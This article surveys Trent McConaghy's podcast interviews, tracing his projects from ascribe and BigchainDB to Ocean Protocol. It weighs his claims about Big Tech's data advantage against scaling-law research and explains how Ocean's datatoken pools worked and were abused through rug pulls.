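# Trent McConaghy's crypto podcast interviews on AI, data ownership and decentralization

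## McConaghy, his projects and the record of interviews

Trent McConaghy is a Canadian AI engineer and entrepreneur who lives in Berlin. He is best known as a co-founder of Ocean Protocol, a project begun in 2017 for publishing, pricing and selling access to data through a blockchain. Before that he started companies that applied AI to computer chip design, and then two early blockchain ventures, ascribe and BigchainDB. Since 2015 he has explained this work on podcasts, most of them for people who follow cryptocurrency. In these interviews he has also given his views on large technology companies' control of data, software that could own money, and the danger from advanced AI.

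Crypto programmes had practical reasons to keep inviting McConaghy, since he had a career in AI before he started in crypto and had a new project to describe every year or two. In Epicenter's *Trent McConaghy* (2020), his fourth appearance on that weekly crypto podcast, the host Sébastien Couture placed him second among the programme's most frequent guests. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made his combination of AI and crypto topical again. The notes to his fifth appearance, Epicenter's *Ocean Protocol*, cover ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney before data markets.

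Listeners need some vocabulary to follow any of these interviews. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, so that no party can alter it alone. Bitcoin, the first well-known one, records payments. A token is a unit on a blockchain that people can hold, send, sell or exchange for a service. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it, and Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for these programs. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body that holds its money and rules in smart contracts. For example, members might vote on a grant, which the contract then pays out without a treasurer's signature.

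Blockchains also differ in who may run them. Anyone can join a permissionless network such as Bitcoin and help to keep the record, whereas a permissioned network admits only approved operators. McConaghy later said that he had spent several years working on permissioned networks and that this had been a mistake.

### From chip design to Ocean

Trent McConaghy began AI research at the Canadian Department of Defense in 1997, according to CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*, a speaker biography for a 2025 crypto conference. The chip-software company Synopsys bought his first start-up, ADA. He earned a doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium. Siemens later bought his second company, Solido, whose software helps engineers design chips. The biography lists Apple, Nvidia and TSMC among Solido's customers. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so the description of Solido's reach is probably McConaghy's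 own.

McConaghy came to digital art through Bitcoin rather than chip design. He told Epicenter that he bought some Bitcoin in 2010, lost the private keys (the secret codes needed to spend the coins), and returned to the subject in 2013 through people he spent time with at Room 77, a Berlin bar. This led him to start ascribe with co-founders including a curator who had worked at the Louvre. They wanted to work out how people could collect digital art and how artists could get paid. Because a digital file can be copied perfectly, having the file doesn't prove ownership. They therefore recorded each work's ownership on the Bitcoin blockchain, where an artist could register a piece and later transfer it to a buyer. They released a test version in 2014 and the full service in 2015.

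The plans went well beyond a gallery. The topics listed for Epicenter's episode *Ascribe* include a plan to crawl the whole internet, match copies of registered works by their similarity, and so add an ownership layer to the existing web. The plan rested on an argument about provenance, the documented history of who has owned a thing. McConaghy said in 2020 that a painting with a proven line of owners back to Leonardo da Vinci is worth a fortune, while the same painting without one is "probably worth zero". He later made the same case for data.

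McConaghy blames scale for ascribe's failure to grow into this. The service ran on Bitcoin, and he saw no remedy for Bitcoin's slowness coming soon. The Adam McBride Show, which interviewed him about ascribe as a forerunner of the art-token boom, gives a different reason in its notes, that the market "simply wasn't ready for it". The two explanations do not fully fit together. If few people were buying, Bitcoin's speed limit can hardly have held the business back at the time, although it would certainly have stopped the internet-wide version.

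McConaghy took the problem of scale into his next project. Epicenter's *BigchainDB* puts Bitcoin's capacity at a handful of operations per second. While other engineers were trying to make blockchains faster, McConaghy's team took a distributed database, the kind of software that already spread enormous amounts of data over many machines, and added blockchain features to it. Finding Genius Podcast's notes to another interview with him list these features as decentralized control, immutability (nobody can quietly rewrite an entry) and the transfer of digital assets. The team first built on RethinkDB and then moved to MongoDB. By the end it also used Tendermint, a procedure that keeps the machines in agreement as long as fewer than a third of them fail or cheat.

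In *BigchainDB*, the abstract of a 2016 conference talk, McConaghy wrote that the system "points to performance of 1 million writes per second", with storage in the petabytes (millions of gigabytes). In its notes from the same year, Epicenter stated outright that BigchainDB could do this, which is a much stronger claim than "points to".

McConaghy openly acknowledged that BigchainDB's speed required a compromise. In a 2016 essay, as he recalled on Epicenter, he argued that designers had to trade off three properties. Decentralization means nobody needs permission to take part. Consistency means everyone ends up with the same record, so no one can spend a coin twice. Scale means the system could serve the whole planet. Bitcoin and Ethereum lacked scale. IPFS, a system for storing files across many computers, lacked consistency because it does not prevent double spending. BigchainDB loosened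 decentralization by having a limited group of known organisations keep the record. He called this three-way trade-off the DCS triangle; most people now know it as the scalability trilemma, the name attached to a similar idea from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. McConaghy thought it was an engineering problem that people would eventually overcome, and by 2020 he believed several newer blockchains were doing so.

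But BigchainDB was only software, and a public database needs somebody to run it. The team set up a German non-profit, the Interplanetary Database (IPDB), and looked for organisations to operate its computers, or nodes. Epicenter listed a global database among the topics of its 2017 episode, *IPDB*, and in the introduction promised storage "accessible to all of humanity".

IPDB stalled, and in 2020 McConaghy blamed the difficulty of recruiting and governing its operators. He told Couture that the technology of a permissioned network is easier, but "the politics and everything else around it is much much harder". He explained that the operators are known organisations and so are legally liable for what the network does. They therefore need an agreement that sets out their rights and responsibilities, and unless its drafters are very careful, the responsibilities outweigh the rights and organisations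 have little reason to sign. Paying operators more would give them a reason, but a small approved group that earns a lot from running nodes might turn into what he called a "cabal", and the network would lose the independence it was built to have.

This seems to me a fair diagnosis of permissioned networks in general, and McConaghy said he had watched team after team make the same mistake. I am less sure that it fully explains IPDB's loss of momentum. He mentioned in the same answer that the team saw more opportunity in Ocean, so some of that loss of momentum was a choice. IPDB also had no token, because its founders saw no need for one. Permissionless networks usually pay strangers in tokens to keep the record, so the lack of a token may have made recruiting even harder, though McConaghy did not draw that connection.

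Ocean developed alongside IPDB. In 2016 and 2017 the team was asking what AI and blockchains could do for each other, and McConaghy had written about decentralized exchanges for data. He recalled that Toyota then came to them because self-driving cars required far more driving data than it had. The team shipped a prototype exchange in spring 2017 and announced it at the Consensus conference in the same week as his third Epicenter interview. The name Ocean followed a month or two later.

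Ocean's first versions again used a permissioned network. McConaghy had expected Ethereum to be too slow and costly, and a test deployment of the early, complicated contracts on it took days. Ocean moved to Ethereum's main network only with its third version, in autumn 2020. That version's contracts have no built-in means of upgrading them, so anybody who wants to change the rules has to publish new contracts and persuade users to switch. McConaghy regarded this friction as a virtue, fairly clearly because of his experience with IPDB.

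### The interviews

Five Epicenter episodes make up the core of the record and follow McConaghy's career almost project by project. Epicenter's *Trent McConaghy* (2016) covers BigchainDB. In Epicenter's *Fred Ehrsam & Trent McConaghy* (2017), he shared the first half with Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase. *Crypto Stories* comes from the podcast of the venture capital firm Village Global, and the "Erik" in it is the firm's co-founder Erik Torenberg. Its notes are undated, but they introduce McConaghy as the founder of Ocean, so the episode is from 2017 or later.

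Another venture firm, Outlier Ventures, interviewed him twice. The later episode, *Blockchain Solutions to Prepare for an AI Future*, dates from when Ocean's crowd-sourced price prediction service, Predictoor, was new. Dutta interviewed him on *Voices of the Data Economy*, once about tokens and DAOs and again in a two-part conversation in early 2023. That August, McConaghy talked to the journalist Laura Shin on Unchained about subjects including data ownership, jobs and a universal basic income.

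From 2024, his invitations increasingly came from programmes about AI. He appeared on AI-Curious, a general AI podcast, and on Mindplex, a futurist show with two robots among its regular hosts. Delysium's *Unlearn Podcast* was a twelve-part series on AI and crypto. His episode, *#10 Brain-Computer Interface, Nature 2.0, and Multipolar Future of AI* (2025), lasts 107 minutes. The Audio Tokens interview lasts two hours. Lukas introduced it in *Trent McConaghy* with the maxim "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", and AI Podcast Picks' *Decentralised compute and merging with AI* gives its release date.

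| Date | Programme and host | Crypto show? | Main subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2015, judging by the weekly numbering | Epicenter 78, Sébastien Couture and Brian Crain | Yes | ascribe | Notes only |
| 11 April 2016 | Epicenter 126, Meher Roy and Couture | Yes | BigchainDB | Notes only |
| 23 May 2017 | Epicenter 184, Couture, with Fred Ehrsam | Yes | Shared data for AI; IPDB | Notes only |
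| Undated, 2017 or later | Village Global, Erik Torenberg | No (venture capital) | Web 3; AI combined with blockchains | Notes only; original deleted |
| 19 November 2020 | Epicenter 366, Couture | Yes | His career; Ocean's third version | Yes, machine-made |
| Undated | Outlier Ventures, earlier episode | Yes | Data silos; the engineering of token systems | Unconfirmed |
| 1 February 2023 | Epicenter 481, Friederike Ernst | Yes | AI after ChatGPT; Ocean's fourth version | Notes only |
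| Early 2023 (second part 9 February) | Voices of the Data Economy 22 and 23, Dutta | No (data economy) | Ocean's plans; the future of AI | Unconfirmed |
| August 2023 | Unchained, Laura Shin | Yes | Control of data; AI and jobs | Unconfirmed |
| Undated | Outlier Ventures, Jamie Burke | Yes | Chip design, Ocean and Predictoor | Unconfirmed |
| 1 March 2024 | AI-Curious | No (AI) | AI | Unconfirmed |
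| Late October 2024 | Mindplex 37, Lisa Rein and the robot Desdemona, with Ben Goertzel | No (AI and futurism) | The ASI Alliance token merger | Unconfirmed |
| 31 March 2025 | Unlearn Podcast 10, Ty | Yes, with AI | Brain-computer interfaces | Unconfirmed |
| 4 August 2025 | Audio Tokens, Lukas | No (AI) | Merging with superintelligent AI | Unconfirmed |

The list omits some interviews, such as a March 2024 Foresight Institute episode, which ivy.fm's *Podcasts about bigchaindb* lists, and McConaghy's appearance with Goertzel on The Jim Rutt Show.

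### How far to trust the record

The 2020 Epicenter transcript is the fullest source for McConaghy's career, but it is unreliable. Software produced it, and at one point BigchainDB appears as "bikini be". That error is easy to correct, but smaller ones can reverse a speaker's meaning. In the passage on IPDB, the transcript has McConaghy saying "this was all tokens", though he then explains that the project had no token because nobody saw the need for one. The transcript also lacks speaker labels, so a reader could easily attribute a long complaint about social networks that push divisive material to McConaghy, when the context shows that Couture made it.

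Where only show notes survive, the wording is the programme's. Epicenter's 2017 notes open with the slogan that data is the new oil, and list a discussion of how an AI might gain "financial dominance over humanity" by selling art. Because the episode had two guests, the notes alone don't show which of them said what, or how seriously.

Several of McConaghy's hosts also had financial ties to Ocean. Outlier Ventures (2017) announced on 20 December that it had made a "significant investment" in Ocean. Jamie Burke, its chief executive at the time, welcomed the deal and later interviewed McConaghy on the firm's podcast. Most episodes of Voices of the Data Economy, including McConaghy's first, carry a notice of support from the Ocean Protocol Foundation. The notes to his two 2023 episodes lack this notice, but that does not show that the support had ended. Ocean's founders account for five of the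 series' 23 episodes.

Mindplex is even closer to McConaghy's projects. Skeptic's *The Road to Singularity* identifies Goertzel as the head of the SingularityNET Foundation and the chief scientist of Mindplex, and lists Mindplex in the same group of companies. SingularityNET and Ocean were partners in the merger discussed in the October 2024 episode, so two parties to the deal were in effect explaining it on a programme that belonged to one of them.

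Epicenter disclosed no investment of this kind in its notes, but Couture was familiar with McConaghy's projects. He appears to recall taking part in the talks about who would run IPDB's nodes, and he introduced the 2020 interview by saying he hoped Ocean would succeed. He still asked McConaghy an awkward question, whether the whole idea of IPDB had been too simple, like putting newspapers on the internet as PDF files. McConaghy replied with his account of what went wrong with IPDB.

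## His argument about Big Tech and data

McConaghy's case against the large technology companies starts with how AI improves. A machine-learning model finds patterns in examples and usually makes fewer mistakes when it has more examples. A company with billions of users collects examples all day as a by-product of its service, so the companies that already have the most users should also end up with the best AI.

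Big Tech's data advantage was the theme of McConaghy's 2017 Epicenter appearance with Fred Ehrsam. According to Epicenter's notes, Google, Facebook and Amazon had a "far greater probability of building strong AI" than smaller companies, simply because of the user data they held. Strong AI means, roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work. The programme contrasted this with a future in which big data sets are stored on public infrastructure and anyone can train AI on them.

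When Ocean was new, McConaghy told Verdict, a business and technology site, that more data lets a company build better models and target advertisements better, so more people click and the company earns more. "Follow the money, it leads back to the data," he said. He said only a handful of companies had both the data and the expertise to mine it. The Ocean Protocol Foundation, the organization behind the project, called their level of control a danger to a free and open society.

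The chain McConaghy described to Verdict ends at revenue. For the leaders to keep pulling ahead, that revenue must also bring in more data, for instance by funding free services that attract more users, and each round must improve accuracy enough for advertisers or customers to notice. Google plausibly meets the first condition. The second depends on how quickly error falls as data grows, and McConaghy was too optimistic about that.

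### The shadow data economy

By 2020 McConaghy was talking less about who would build strong AI and more about what data collection was doing to ordinary people. He told Epicenter that there was a "shadow data economy", a trade in personal data that people can't see or control. The name comes from shadow banking, which strictly means lending by firms that aren't supervised as banks. McConaghy used that term more loosely, for the hidden dealings that led to the 2008 financial crisis. He thought a data crisis had been building in the same way for ten or twenty years, too slowly for most people to notice. Crypto had responded to the financial crisis with open money, and Ocean was supposed to respond to the data crisis with an open data economy.

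The comparison works well for secrecy but less well for the crisis. In 2008 banks failed and everyone could see the losses, whereas the harms from data collection are spread over many people and years and are much harder to measure.

McConaghy thought the companies were profiting from a gap in knowledge. In his view, most people just want to share photos, and those who understand the trade feel they can't do anything about it. A company can therefore group a million or a billion users, mine their data, and use the results to sell them things or change how they behave. He had made a similar point to IBTimes, saying users might have given Google and Facebook official consent but not "ethical consent", because they didn't know how far the mining went.

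He blamed advertising for putting the platforms' interests in conflict with their users'. A platform that sells targeted advertisements earns more when it knows more about each person, whether or not that person benefits. McConaghy said this threatened personal sovereignty, by which he meant people's ability to make decisions and act on them without fear of oppression. Governments were part of the problem too, since the data reached surveillance programmes such as PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

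McConaghy then turned to elections. He said organizations use data to sway voters, which can put a president in office who then ignores a pandemic, and he called this one of the big levers behind a quarter of a million deaths. This is the weakest part of the interview. Campaigns do try to target voters, but he gave no evidence that targeting had changed a result, and his conclusion also assumes that a different president would have prevented many of the deaths.

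His account of reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, is more concrete. Couture brought it up, annoyed that some French public services required it. McConaghy explained that users often get two puzzles in a row. The first checks that they are human. The second shows pictures that Google hasn't yet classified, and users label them for Google's image-recognition models by marking the ones with a truck. He guessed that 99% of people didn't know this. He also thought the puzzles were getting harder because the models had already learned the easy pictures.

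With Google's reCAPTCHA, the user does a small piece of labelling work in return for access to a website, and Google gets the value. McConaghy preferred a rival, hCaptcha, which pays the website for the labelling and might eventually give the user a share. He mentioned that Ocean was working with Human Protocol, the project behind hCaptcha, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Any one person's share would presumably be tiny, but he was right that people were supplying useful labour without knowing it.

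### Antitrust and co-operatives

Couture asked whether the real problem was capitalism. McConaghy replied, "I don't think we need to rethink capitalism," and he thought doing so would be very hard even if it were needed. Instead, he wanted governments to enforce existing competition and privacy laws and people to form co-operatives.

McConaghy argued that even under capitalism, monopolies are considered unhealthy. The United States passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, strengthened it a couple of decades later, and used it to break up Rockefeller's Standard Oil and eventually AT&T. He said today's technology companies were larger and more dominant than those, but regulators had forgotten they could use the law. This criticism was a little unfair by then, because the US Justice Department had sued Google over its dominance of search a month before the episode came out.

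He called co-operatives the "happier answer". In the part of rural Saskatchewan where he grew up, the grocery store was a co-op and the main bank was a credit union. His main example was the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, which he believed had about 100,000 farmers as members. They sold it their wheat and barley, and it marketed the grain, shipped it to the ports and on to Asia, and paid them dividends. He thought blockchains would make co-operatives much easier to set up, as DAOs. Ocean's technical white paper of October 2020 likewise presented "data DAOs as data co-ops".

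He already had an example for data in Swash, a union of thousands of people who sold their browsing histories together through Ocean. Farmers who sold their wheat through the Wheat Pool kept it from other grain companies, but Google keeps the data it has collected on Swash's members even after they sell their browsing histories. A data co-op can therefore earn its members some money and give smaller AI companies data to train on, while the largest companies keep their lead. To reduce that lead, members would have to stop giving the platforms their data, or regulators would have to intervene.

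The Wheat Pool's later history is also less encouraging than McConaghy made it sound. It listed shares on the Toronto Stock Exchange in 1996 and later stopped being a co-operative. A co-operative still needs capital, and an AI company needs far more of it than a grain elevator does.

Village Global's notes mention another remedy, tokenizing several of the web's biggest companies to align their interests with their users'. Presumably users would hold some of the tokens and gain when the company did. This might share the profits more fairly, but users who profit from advertising would have one more reason to tolerate data collection.

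### How much does more data help?

In the 2020 interview, McConaghy used error rates to illustrate the value of data. He said an AI developer who wanted to cut error from 30% to 10%, then to 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, would need "10x more data" for each step.

Researchers usually describe the relationship between error and the amount of data, N, with a power law, in which error is proportional to N^(-a) and the exponent a measures how quickly error falls. Cutting error to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. That is ten times as much if a is 1, as McConaghy said, but about 2,150 times as much if a is 0.3.

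The best-known early measurements, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), were available well before the interview. Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on increasingly large subsets of several data sets. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but they usually found one between 0.07 and 0.35. The table applies their exponents to McConaghy's rule.

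| Task | Exponent a | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to cut error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConaghy's rule | 1 | 90% | 10 times |
| Lower theoretical value | 0.5 | 68% | 100 times |
| Recognizing images | 0.309 | 51% | About 1,700 times |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | 50% | About 2,200 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 26% | About 65 million times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | Over a quadrillion times |

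The last column extends the curves far beyond anything Hestness and colleagues tested, so it is only useful for comparison. The measures also differ. The next-word figure is for loss, a score of how much probability the model gave to the right word, whereas the other measured rows are based on wrong answers. The exponent also depends on what counts as a wrong answer, rising from 0.309 to 0.488 when Hestness and colleagues accepted the right label anywhere in an image model's top five guesses.

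McConaghy was speaking off the cuff, and his essay on blockchains and AI gives a more realistic picture. Arnold (2017), in *Blockchain Quote to Note*, quotes a passage in which error falls below 5% when the data sets are a thousand times larger. The passage contrasts 5% with 18%. If error started at roughly 18%, it falls as a power of data size with an exponent of about 0.19, so ten times the data removes about a third of the errors.

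*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives similarly low figures for language models and offers a reason for them. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and with little data these weak relationships are indistinguishable from chance. More data lets a model use words from further back, but each extension takes a lot of extra text and removes only a little of the remaining uncertainty. From these two rates, the researchers calculated exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and models they trained from scratch fitted the predictions well. They worked at academic scale, so the largest commercial models might behave differently.

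In the standard formula, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, a model's error, measured as loss, also approaches a fixed minimum however much data or computing power the developer adds. Some error remains because text is partly unpredictable and some labels in any large data set are wrong. McConaghy's 0.01% may be out of reach for many tasks.

This weakens his argument about Big Tech but doesn't refute it. With an exponent of 0.3, a start-up with a tenth of Google's data would make about twice as many errors as Google, compared with ten times as many under his rule. But if customers insist on half the errors, the start-up needs ten times the data, which it probably can't get. A data lead matters most in markets where small differences in accuracy are worth a lot of money, such as advertising.

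### Data or computing power?

The leading AI companies now face a data shortage too. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that there were about 300 trillion word pieces of usable public human-written text, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

Developers can partly make up for this with more computing power. They can train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which up to about four passes were almost as good as new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data by combining several models and tuning their training more carefully.

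Text written by AI also helps when it is mixed with web text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Meta's researchers trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. With larger amounts of data, a mix of one third AI-rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up. Developers therefore still need human writing, but those who can pay for more computing can get more out of it.

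That makes computing power look like the larger barrier today, and Anthropic's accounts support this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no search engine or social network, so by the 2017 argument it should have struggled. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

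Anthropic has promised to spend far more in future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) treats the $895 billion as a bill for computing, which is probably a little too simple, since the figure covers purchase and lease commitments in general.

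Training data costs money too, but the publicly known sums are much smaller. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. It spent more than six times that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison is rough because a settlement isn't a market price for data.

A data lead is also hard to keep. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model learns some of what the stronger one did without training on the original data. A company that sells access to its model can't completely prevent this.

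The best reply on McConaghy's side is that all this concerns public text. OpenMined, a privacy-technology project that he praised in 2020, argues in *No, AI hasn't run out of data* that developers built almost all of today's large models from the public web. Developers can't recreate private records, such as a hospital's scans or a haulier's delivery records, by buying more chips or rephrasing web pages. According to the notes to McConaghy's interview with Azeem Azhar, *Creating the Data Economy* (2019), people analysed only 1% of the data created in 2016. Much of the rest was surely worthless, but some would be valuable to the right buyer.

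I think this reply is correct, but it supports a different conclusion from the one McConaghy drew in 2017. Much of this specialist data is held by hospitals, carmakers and freight companies, not by Google and Facebook. Its scarcity is a good reason to build a way for such organizations to sell access safely, but it doesn't show that Big Tech's store of user data is what keeps competitors out of AI.

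## How he explained Ocean Protocol and data marketplaces

In his 2020 Epicenter interview, McConaghy traced Ocean to one of these carmakers, Toyota, whose need for more driving data led to the prototype exchange of May 2017. In an essay from that year, quoted in Wilser's *Is Crypto-AI Really a Match Made in Heaven?*, he wrote that the general aim was to "connect data-haves with data-have-nots".

He summed up the design as "your keys, your data", adapting the Bitcoin saying that whoever holds the private keys holds the coins. Ocean's third version implemented this with ordinary Ethereum tokens.

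### How a sale works

Suppose a haulage firm wants to sell a spreadsheet of its delivery times. On Ocean Market, the web shop that Ocean's team runs, it enters a title, a description and the file's web address. Ocean's contracts then create a datatoken for that file alone. A buyer pays OCEAN for 1.0 datatoken and sends it back to the publisher to get access. According to Ocean's technical white paper of September 2022, the file's address is stored on the blockchain in encrypted form, and when the datatoken arrives, a program called Provider decrypts the address and delivers the file.

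McConaghy compared datatokens to Unisocks, a token from the team behind the exchange Uniswap. People can trade a tenth of a Unisocks token or hold a hundred of them, but anyone who sends back a whole one gets a pair of real socks in the post. Datatokens work the same way, so people can speculate on them without wanting the data. The comparison leaves out that a publisher, unlike someone selling a pair of socks, can supply the same file to any number of buyers and create as many datatokens as they like. Datatokens are therefore scarce only if the publisher limits them, which later caused a lot of trouble.

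Datatokens used a standard token type, so existing crypto software worked with them straight away. A crypto wallet became a data wallet, and a crypto exchange could trade access to data. A customer can copy an ordinary access code and pass it to friends, but the standard solved this problem because nobody can spend the same datatoken twice. The blockchain still can't stop a buyer from copying a spreadsheet they have downloaded. For plain files, Ocean controls the first sale, and after that the seller has to rely on the licence.

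Couture was surprised that a decentralized data market would let publishers keep their files on Google Drive, and he asked about availability, censorship and privacy. McConaghy replied that "you have to be pragmatic". People already keep their data on Google Drive and Dropbox, and Ocean needs only a web address, so it can start there and lead them gradually towards decentralized storage. He added that one person supplies the file in any case, so that end of the system is centralized wherever the file is stored. He also said that publishers will lose customers if their files keep disappearing.

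This answer is reasonable for someone who buys a datatoken and uses it the same day. It is weaker for people who hold datatokens as an investment, which Ocean also encouraged. If Google suspends the publisher's account, these investors own a claim to a file that nobody can open.

### Compute-to-data

Some sellers can't let their data leave their premises. Ocean offers them compute-to-data, which runs the buyer's algorithm where the data is stored and releases only the result. In the white paper's example, a data scientist called Alice buys access to Bob's private records. Bob approves her algorithm, which trains a model on his premises. The model stays there, and Alice sends it new cases and receives predictions. If Bob thinks the model is unlikely to reveal anyone's details, he can let her download it.

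McConaghy gave the example of a medical researcher in the United States who wants to learn from 10,000 hospitals around the world. The traditional method is to negotiate with them one at a time and copy all the records into a central database. In federated learning, the records stay in the hospitals and the model goes from hospital to hospital. The model starts out random. A hospital in Berlin trains it on its own patients' records and passes on only the changes to the model, then hospitals in Paris and Lyon do the same in turn, and the error keeps falling.

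Google had made this technique popular, but McConaghy objected that Google then "gets to play the middleman" and may learn something from the updates. He wanted Ocean to coordinate the hospitals instead, with datatokens controlling who may train on which records. He called this a dream and said nobody had yet built it on Ocean. A simpler use would be to compute an average across Canada's provinces, whose health data rules conflict so much, he said, that no way of pooling the records satisfies them all.

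He slightly overstated the legal restrictions when he said that under GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, certain sensitive data can never leave Europe. The law allows transfers abroad under safeguards, although a hospital might well prefer to avoid the paperwork and the risk.

The white paper also understates the privacy risk of releasing results computed from private data. It treats a simple average as safe because averaging hides individuals. Suppose a buyer learns that the average bill for 100 patients is €500, and that the average for the same group without one patient is €495. The totals are €50,000 and €49,005, so the missing patient's bill was €995. A hospital can prevent this by refusing overlapping requests or adding random noise, and the white paper lists noise as an option. But it leaves the data's owner to decide which algorithms to trust, which would be hard for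 a small clinic.

### Setting the price by formula

People had asked McConaghy since Ocean's earliest days how a publisher should price a data set. For Ocean's third version, he took an answer from decentralized finance (DeFi), financial services that run on smart contracts. Each publisher could open a pool, an automated market maker holding both OCEAN and the new datatoken. Others could add money to the pool, which Ocean called staking, and earn a share of the trading fees.

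Ocean adapted its pools from Balancer, an exchange project that McConaghy advised. By the time of the interview, 70% of a pool's value was in OCEAN and 30% in datatokens. These weights enter the price of a datatoken:

price = (OCEAN in the pool / 0.7) / (datatokens in the pool / 0.3)

A pool with 700 OCEAN and 100 datatokens therefore gives a price of 1,000 / 333.3, or 3 OCEAN per datatoken. Ignoring fees, every trade must also keep OCEAN^0.7 × datatokens^0.3 constant. If someone buys 50 datatokens, 50 remain, so the pool must end up with 700 × 2^(0.3/0.7), or about 942 OCEAN. The buyer pays about 242 OCEAN, and the price rises to about 8.1 OCEAN.

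So one purchase has nearly tripled the price of a file that hasn't changed, and a researcher who needs the file must now pay the higher price. Adding money without buying anything also raised the price. If a staker puts 300 OCEAN into the original pool, the formula raises the price from 3 to about 4.3.

In *Ocean Market Balancer Simulations*, a set of course slides, McConaghy (2021) wrote that publishers in practice created as few datatokens as they could, because a small pool needed less of their own OCEAN to reach the price they wanted. Then stakers arrived and the price shot up.

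He also said that Ocean had changed the weights twice, from 10% OCEAN and 90% datatoken to equal shares and then to 70/30, and that this "helped a lot". The formula explains why the changes helped. Each pool in the table starts with 100 datatokens at a price of 3 OCEAN, and the figures ignore fees and limits on the size of a single trade.

| OCEAN / datatoken weights | OCEAN needed to open the pool | Price after someone buys 50 datatokens | Share of the OCEAN lost if someone sells 100 new datatokens |
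|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 33 | 3,072 | 99.8% |
| 50/50 | 300 | 12 | 50% |
| 70/30 | 700 | 8.1 | 26% |

The first design was very cheap for publishers, which must have seemed attractive in a new market with few data sets. But a single buyer could raise the price a thousandfold.

### Rug pulls and data quality

The last column of the table matters because publishers could create more datatokens at almost no cost. In the 70/30 pool, a publisher who sells 100 new datatokens takes about 180 OCEAN, and the price falls from 3 to about 1.1. The publisher can then create more and sell again, while the stakers and earlier buyers bear the loss. Crypto traders call this a rug pull because an insider takes out the money and leaves everyone else with tokens worth very little.

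Ocean Protocol's *OceanONDA V4 is now live with data NFTs, solving rug pulls* (2022) attributes rug pulls to a different method, in which people with large stakes suddenly withdrew them. This would also work, because someone who owned 38% of the example pool could withdraw their whole stake in OCEAN, removing half the pool's OCEAN and halving the price.

Three weeks after Ocean Market opened, McConaghy told Couture that it already had rug pulls, fraud and people hyping "initial data offerings" on Twitter, much like the coin offerings of 2017. He saw this as a small copy of the crypto market and said, "This is how markets are born." Avark's *A More Liquid Commodity* describes one case, in which the founder of a project called CivicTechHub withdrew much of the money in its pool on 13 November, six days before the episode came out. Avark advised being careful even when the team behind a data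 set looks strong.

Such cases count against McConaghy's claim that the amount of money in a pool indicates the quality of the data. He argued that stakers act as curators because they put their own OCEAN behind data sets they believe in. Ocean Market therefore listed the pools with the most money first, and he said the spam ended up at the bottom with "two dollars liquidity". He thought the signal was imperfect but made a good first cut.

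It probably did get rid of spam, but it may not have stopped fraud, because a dishonest publisher could reach the top of the list by staking their own OCEAN and withdraw it later. Stakers also earned their fees from trading, so they had reason to look for pools that people traded, whether or not anybody used the data. By 2022, Ocean Protocol reported that the volume of datatoken trading was 100 times that of data use. In his slides, McConaghy acknowledges the danger that a datatoken's price would drift away from what people would pay to use the data.

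According to the slides, Ocean hadn't found these problems earlier because the team skipped detailed simulations of the market before launch. They did so partly because Balancer's pools were already running elsewhere, and McConaghy jokingly called the approach "Test in prod", meaning on live users. This is a little surprising, since his previous company sold software for checking chip designs before manufacture. Some people made money in the market and others lost it, but he pointed out that Ocean had labelled it a beta and that people had chosen their own level of risk.

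### The fourth version and the end of the pools

Ocean released its fourth version in June 2022, about eight months before McConaghy discussed it on Epicenter. It was supposed to prevent rug pulls through one-sided staking. When someone added OCEAN, the pool created enough new datatokens to keep the price steady, and when they withdrew it, the pool destroyed datatokens. In the earlier example, if a staker adds 300 OCEAN, the pool creates about 43 datatokens and the price stays at 3. Large stakers could no longer move the price just by adding or withdrawing OCEAN, though traders still could.

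Ocean dropped the pools soon afterwards. The September 2022 white paper says Ocean Market supports fixed pricing, although other passages still describe pools. Ocean Protocol's *Liquidity Pools [deprecated]* advises everyone to take their money out but gives no reason for the change. A CryptoPotato article that reads like an advertisement for Ocean connects the redesign to losses from rug pulls and impermanent loss.

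Impermanent loss is the value a staker loses, compared with holding the same tokens, when the price moves. After the price in the example rises from 3 to 8.1, the pool's contents are worth about 1,346 OCEAN. The original 700 OCEAN and 100 datatokens would have been worth about 1,508 outside the pool, so the stakers are about 11% worse off before fees. One-sided staking couldn't prevent this, because the loss comes from other people's trades. CryptoPotato's explanation is therefore believable, though the source isn't neutral. With fixed pricing, the seller sets the price, which is simpler for buyers but brings back the problem the pools were meant to solve.

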